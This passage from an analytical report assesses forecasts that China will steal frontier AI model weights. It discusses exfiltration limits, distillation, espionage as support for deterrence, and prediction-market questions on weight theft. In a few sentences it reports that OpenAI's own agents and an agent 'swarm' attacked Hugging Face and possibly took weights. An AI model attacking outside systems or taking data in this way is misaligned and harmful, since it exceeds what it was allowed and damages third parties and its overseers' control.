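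Limits on outgoing data make larger files take longer to steal. In the scenario, Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, and stealing it under such limits would take more than three months. If a limit makes 10 terabytes take three months, 2 terabytes would take 18 days. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who commented on the scenario before its release, later thought China would probably have stolen the weights again. He had become less confident in such limits because developers were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and because a thief might be able to compress a model more than he had assumed.

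Greenblatt also thought the forecast had neglected distillation, which might let China obtain much of what a model had learned from reinforcement learning without copying the whole model file. Distillation would matter more if models came to get most of their ability from reinforcement learning.

Dean expected frontier models to take up 8 terabytes by December 2026, but Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Leading American companies do not publish the size of their models and may have much larger ones.

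If smaller files cut the whole delay to one month, this report's invented example gives a gain of $40 million when the lag is three months and a loss of $35 million when it is two. Those amounts would be far too small in the scenario, where AI makes research 5 times as fast by April 2027 and 25 times as fast by August. A state that expected this speedup would pay a great deal for even one month, so Greenblatt's view is the more plausible one if the files really are small.

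#### How the forecast has done so far

Dean does not expect the theft until early 2027. Of the forecasts that people can already check, the one that has held up best is that China would stay about six months behind until the theft. That is close to the estimate from 80,000 Hours, though Epoch AI's averages for open-weight models were shorter. Dean's security levels for December 2026, SL3 for weights and SL2 for secrets, also fit the best available judgement of the leading companies' security, but this is only weak confirmation because there are no published audits.

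Dean was probably right about weak incentives in 2025, since OpenAI's own staff have said the company cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. He expected companies to improve because their lead over China had become more valuable, but the reasons for improvement in 2026 seem to be different. OpenAI moved engineers to security work in August, soon after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face and outside researchers had broken into its code.

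The forecast has been less accurate on China. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* describes Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Z.ai in November 2026 as separate companies with their own models, so there is no sign of the predicted merger. Dean also thought Chinese companies would have no reason to become less open until they reached the frontier and feared helping the United States. But Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. In August, the forecasting group Sentinel had reported that a Chinese open-source company was delaying the release of weights for the first time, citing cyber risks.

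These companies seem to worry more about misuse and their own government than about American spies. China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and models it considers "world-leading" could face limits on use abroad. Whatever its cause, the change matters for theft because Chinese laboratories now hold models that others cannot simply download, and anyone who used to wait for a free download may have to wait longer.

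In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, estimated that AI had progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued and the timing of the theft depends on how capable the models are, the theft would happen in early 2028, about 34 months after the scenario's publication instead of 22. The group also found that the top American companies were within two months of one another, whereas the scenario had put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead. A thief therefore has several targets of similar value and can choose the least secure.

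Nobody can check the forecast of 20 compromised employees, because the public evidence is compatible with either 20 undetected spies or none. The US Department of Justice has announced one arrest at OpenAI, over the recording device, and prosecutors later said they knew of no evidence of espionage.

Dean's forecast that OpenBrain will be able to stop top state attackers from stealing its weights by December 2027 now looks optimistic. Hashim, in *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*, quotes Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky as saying that keeping states from stealing weights would require "extreme" measures that seemed incompatible in the near term with fast AI development. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no products to sell, put off building some internet controls for its tests because it needed to keep up with new models. Dean's timetable also relies on a large government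 effort that begins after a theft, and that effort may never start if China steals nothing or nobody notices the theft.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for AI competition between the United States and China in 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and faster adoption and lower prices help China compete in the rest of the world.

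Anthropic attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. It says the outcome depends on whether the United States closes loopholes in its chip controls and stops Chinese developers from distilling American models. It cites a study that found stronger controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic expects that advantage to compound, since more chips also allow more experiments. It would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends, so its claim that they would work deserves some caution.

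Anthropic calls distillation "systematic industrial espionage", but neither scenario includes an insider or a stolen file of weights. This omission matters most in the first scenario, because a single successful theft could remove most of the lead for a while. If China made one attempt every three months and each had a 5% chance of success, the lead would have about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of surviving two years of attempts.

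By December 2026, policy had moved towards the first scenario. The American government had restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. Anthropic's new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collected from Claude by around 90% to 99%, according to early evidence described by the company. But the lag was still much closer to that in the second scenario.

Blocking distillation at one company may also move it to another. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report that the two Chinese companies turned to OpenAI's flagship after Anthropic tightened its defences. The claims about Astra come from anonymous sources, and nobody has published technical records to support them. OpenAI said in September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and it linked a core group of them to Moonshot. If the reports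 are right, distillers look for the easiest route, like others who try to take AI companies' technology. They would have a reason to consider recruiting insiders only once every good model was hard to query.

### Spying as a support for deterrence

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic think a large American lead is the safest outcome. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues would rather have the major powers deter each other by threatening sabotage. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and spies can help keep it stable.

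A simple calculation shows the role of spies. Let G be what a state gains if it races ahead successfully, H what it loses if a rival sabotages the project, and m the chance that the rival notices and succeeds in stopping it. Racing has a negative expected value if

m > G / (G + H).

Suppose a state would gain $300 billion (G) if its AI project succeeded and lose $100 billion (H) if a rival sabotaged it. The probability of sabotage (m) must then exceed 75% to deter the state from racing. Suppose also that sabotage works nine times out of ten once the rival knows about the project. If the rival has a 50% chance of finding out, m is 45% and racing is still worthwhile. If spies raise that chance to 90%, m rises to 81%, which is enough to deter racing.

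This gives states a motive to spy that has little to do with catching up. A government might place someone in a laboratory to learn how large the next training run will be, even if it never intends to use the laboratory's methods. By the same logic, a completely sealed laboratory could alarm a rival government more than a laboratory with a few leaks would.

Relying on spies in this way can also lead to theft, because someone with enough access to report on a secret project can often copy its methods. Spies also make mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country is secretly racing, and that its rival's spies are right 90% of the time whether it is or not. A report of racing is then correct only half the time, because true alarms (0.1 × 0.9) are as common as false ones (0.9 × 0.1). A state that acted on every such report would often sabotage a harmless project.

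The threat of sabotage also has to be credible on both sides. Dean forecasts that by December 2027 American cyberattacks would slow Chinese AI research by 40%, while Chinese attacks would slow American research by only 5%. The ten participants in his workshop thought sabotage could extend the United States' lead by a month within three months if American AI could handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as Chinese AI could. If cyberattacks are that one-sided, China could deter the United States only by threatening something else, such as physical attacks on data centres. China would also have a stronger reason to steal the models that give the United States its advantage in hacking.

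The argument is a proposed strategy without a date, so events cannot prove it right or wrong. The incident channel and dialogue of September 2026 are unlikely to replace spying, because neither government will readily trust the other's account of its most secret projects.

### Questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms publish probabilities that an event will happen by a deadline, usually with written rules on what counts. People on Manifold bet mostly with play money, while Metaculus combines its users' forecasts. Few people have forecast thefts from AI laboratories on either platform, so those probabilities deserve much less weight than the ones on popular questions.

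Manifold's question *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights...* stood at 41% in May 2026, with about 36 traders. It resolves as yes only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and believes that the attackers stole the weights of a proprietary model before 2027. Theft by an employee who copied the weights might not count. None of the four is known to have made such an announcement by early December, so the question will probably resolve as no.

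The 41% estimate was high for a period of less than eight months. It corresponds to about a 6.5% chance each month, and at that rate the chance of a disclosure before 2030 would be about 95%. Two automated traders gave much lower estimates of 18% and about 25%. One of them reasoned that the question would resolve yes only if someone stole from a leading laboratory, the stolen material was weights, and the laboratory announced it.

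That reasoning explains why such questions tend to understate theft itself:

chance of yes = chance of theft × chance that the victim finds out × chance that it tells the public

If there is a 40% chance of a theft before the deadline, a 50% chance that the victim notices in time and a 50% chance that it then announces the theft, the question should stand at 10%, a quarter of the chance of theft. Short deadlines widen this gap because detection and investigation take time. The SolarWinds intruders, for example, stayed undetected for about 14 months. At these detection and disclosure rates, however, Manifold's 41% would have required a 164% chance of theft, so its traders must have expected much more disclosure or been too confident.

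Rules that require the victim or an authority to name the thief lower the probability further. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* covers thefts before 2030 and had a probability of 50% in December 2025. The developer must have annual revenue of over $500 million, and the stolen model must have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A Western government, the victim or a major security firm must blame a sophisticated Russian group, and a major news outlet must support any statement by the victim or a firm. Investigative journalism can also be enough if it meets a high standard. Only three people had traded, so the 50% is very weak evidence. It seems too high for one country under such strict rules, even though Russia's shortage of chips gives it a reason to steal a finished model.

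Governments sometimes accuse foreign companies in public. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports the September warning in which three American agencies blamed Chinese developers for distillation. The distillation left traces in several companies' customer records, but an agency that learned of stolen weights from its own source in Beijing might stay silent to protect that source.

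Forecasters give higher probabilities to questions with looser wording. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* showed a median probability of 65%, from only six forecasters, that a frontier laboratory's weights would be stolen or leaked before 2030. RAND counted one earlier case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. If such leaks continued at a rate of one every four years, based on one leak from 2023 to 2026, the chance of another in the following three years would be 53%. With two leaks in those four years, it would be 78%. However, the earlier leaks involved weights that developers had shared with outsiders, which the leading American companies now rarely do with their best models.

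The answer also depends a lot on which model and year a question covers. In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), 57 forecasters gave a 1% chance that a large language model from Meta would leak before 2023, and it did not. A different Meta model leaked in 2023, so anyone who took the forecast to mean that Meta's weights were safe would soon have been wrong.

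Forecasters have also considered theft by AI agents. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"...* is about whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 took any of OpenAI's weights. In September, 14 forecasters put the chance at 7%, which again covers only a confirmed theft.

Forecasts of how soon followers will catch up may be more useful to someone deciding whether to steal. In April 2026, Sentinel's forecasters expected, on average, that an open-source model would be as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. In a later forecast, they gave a 73% chance that by March 2027 a Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch's index, a score they treated as the level of Anthropic's Fable.

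According to the April estimate, stealing Mythos that month would have saved a thief about eight months of waiting. Using the invented example's numbers, the theft would have been worth $265 million in April. By August it would no longer have been profitable, because less than 4.5 months of waiting remained. The estimate's wide range makes early theft more attractive than the average alone implies. If the wait were equally likely to last 2 or 14 months, it would still average eight, but the theft would be worth about $303 million. This is because a thief loses no more if the free model comes very soon than if it comes after three months, but gains a great deal if it comes late.
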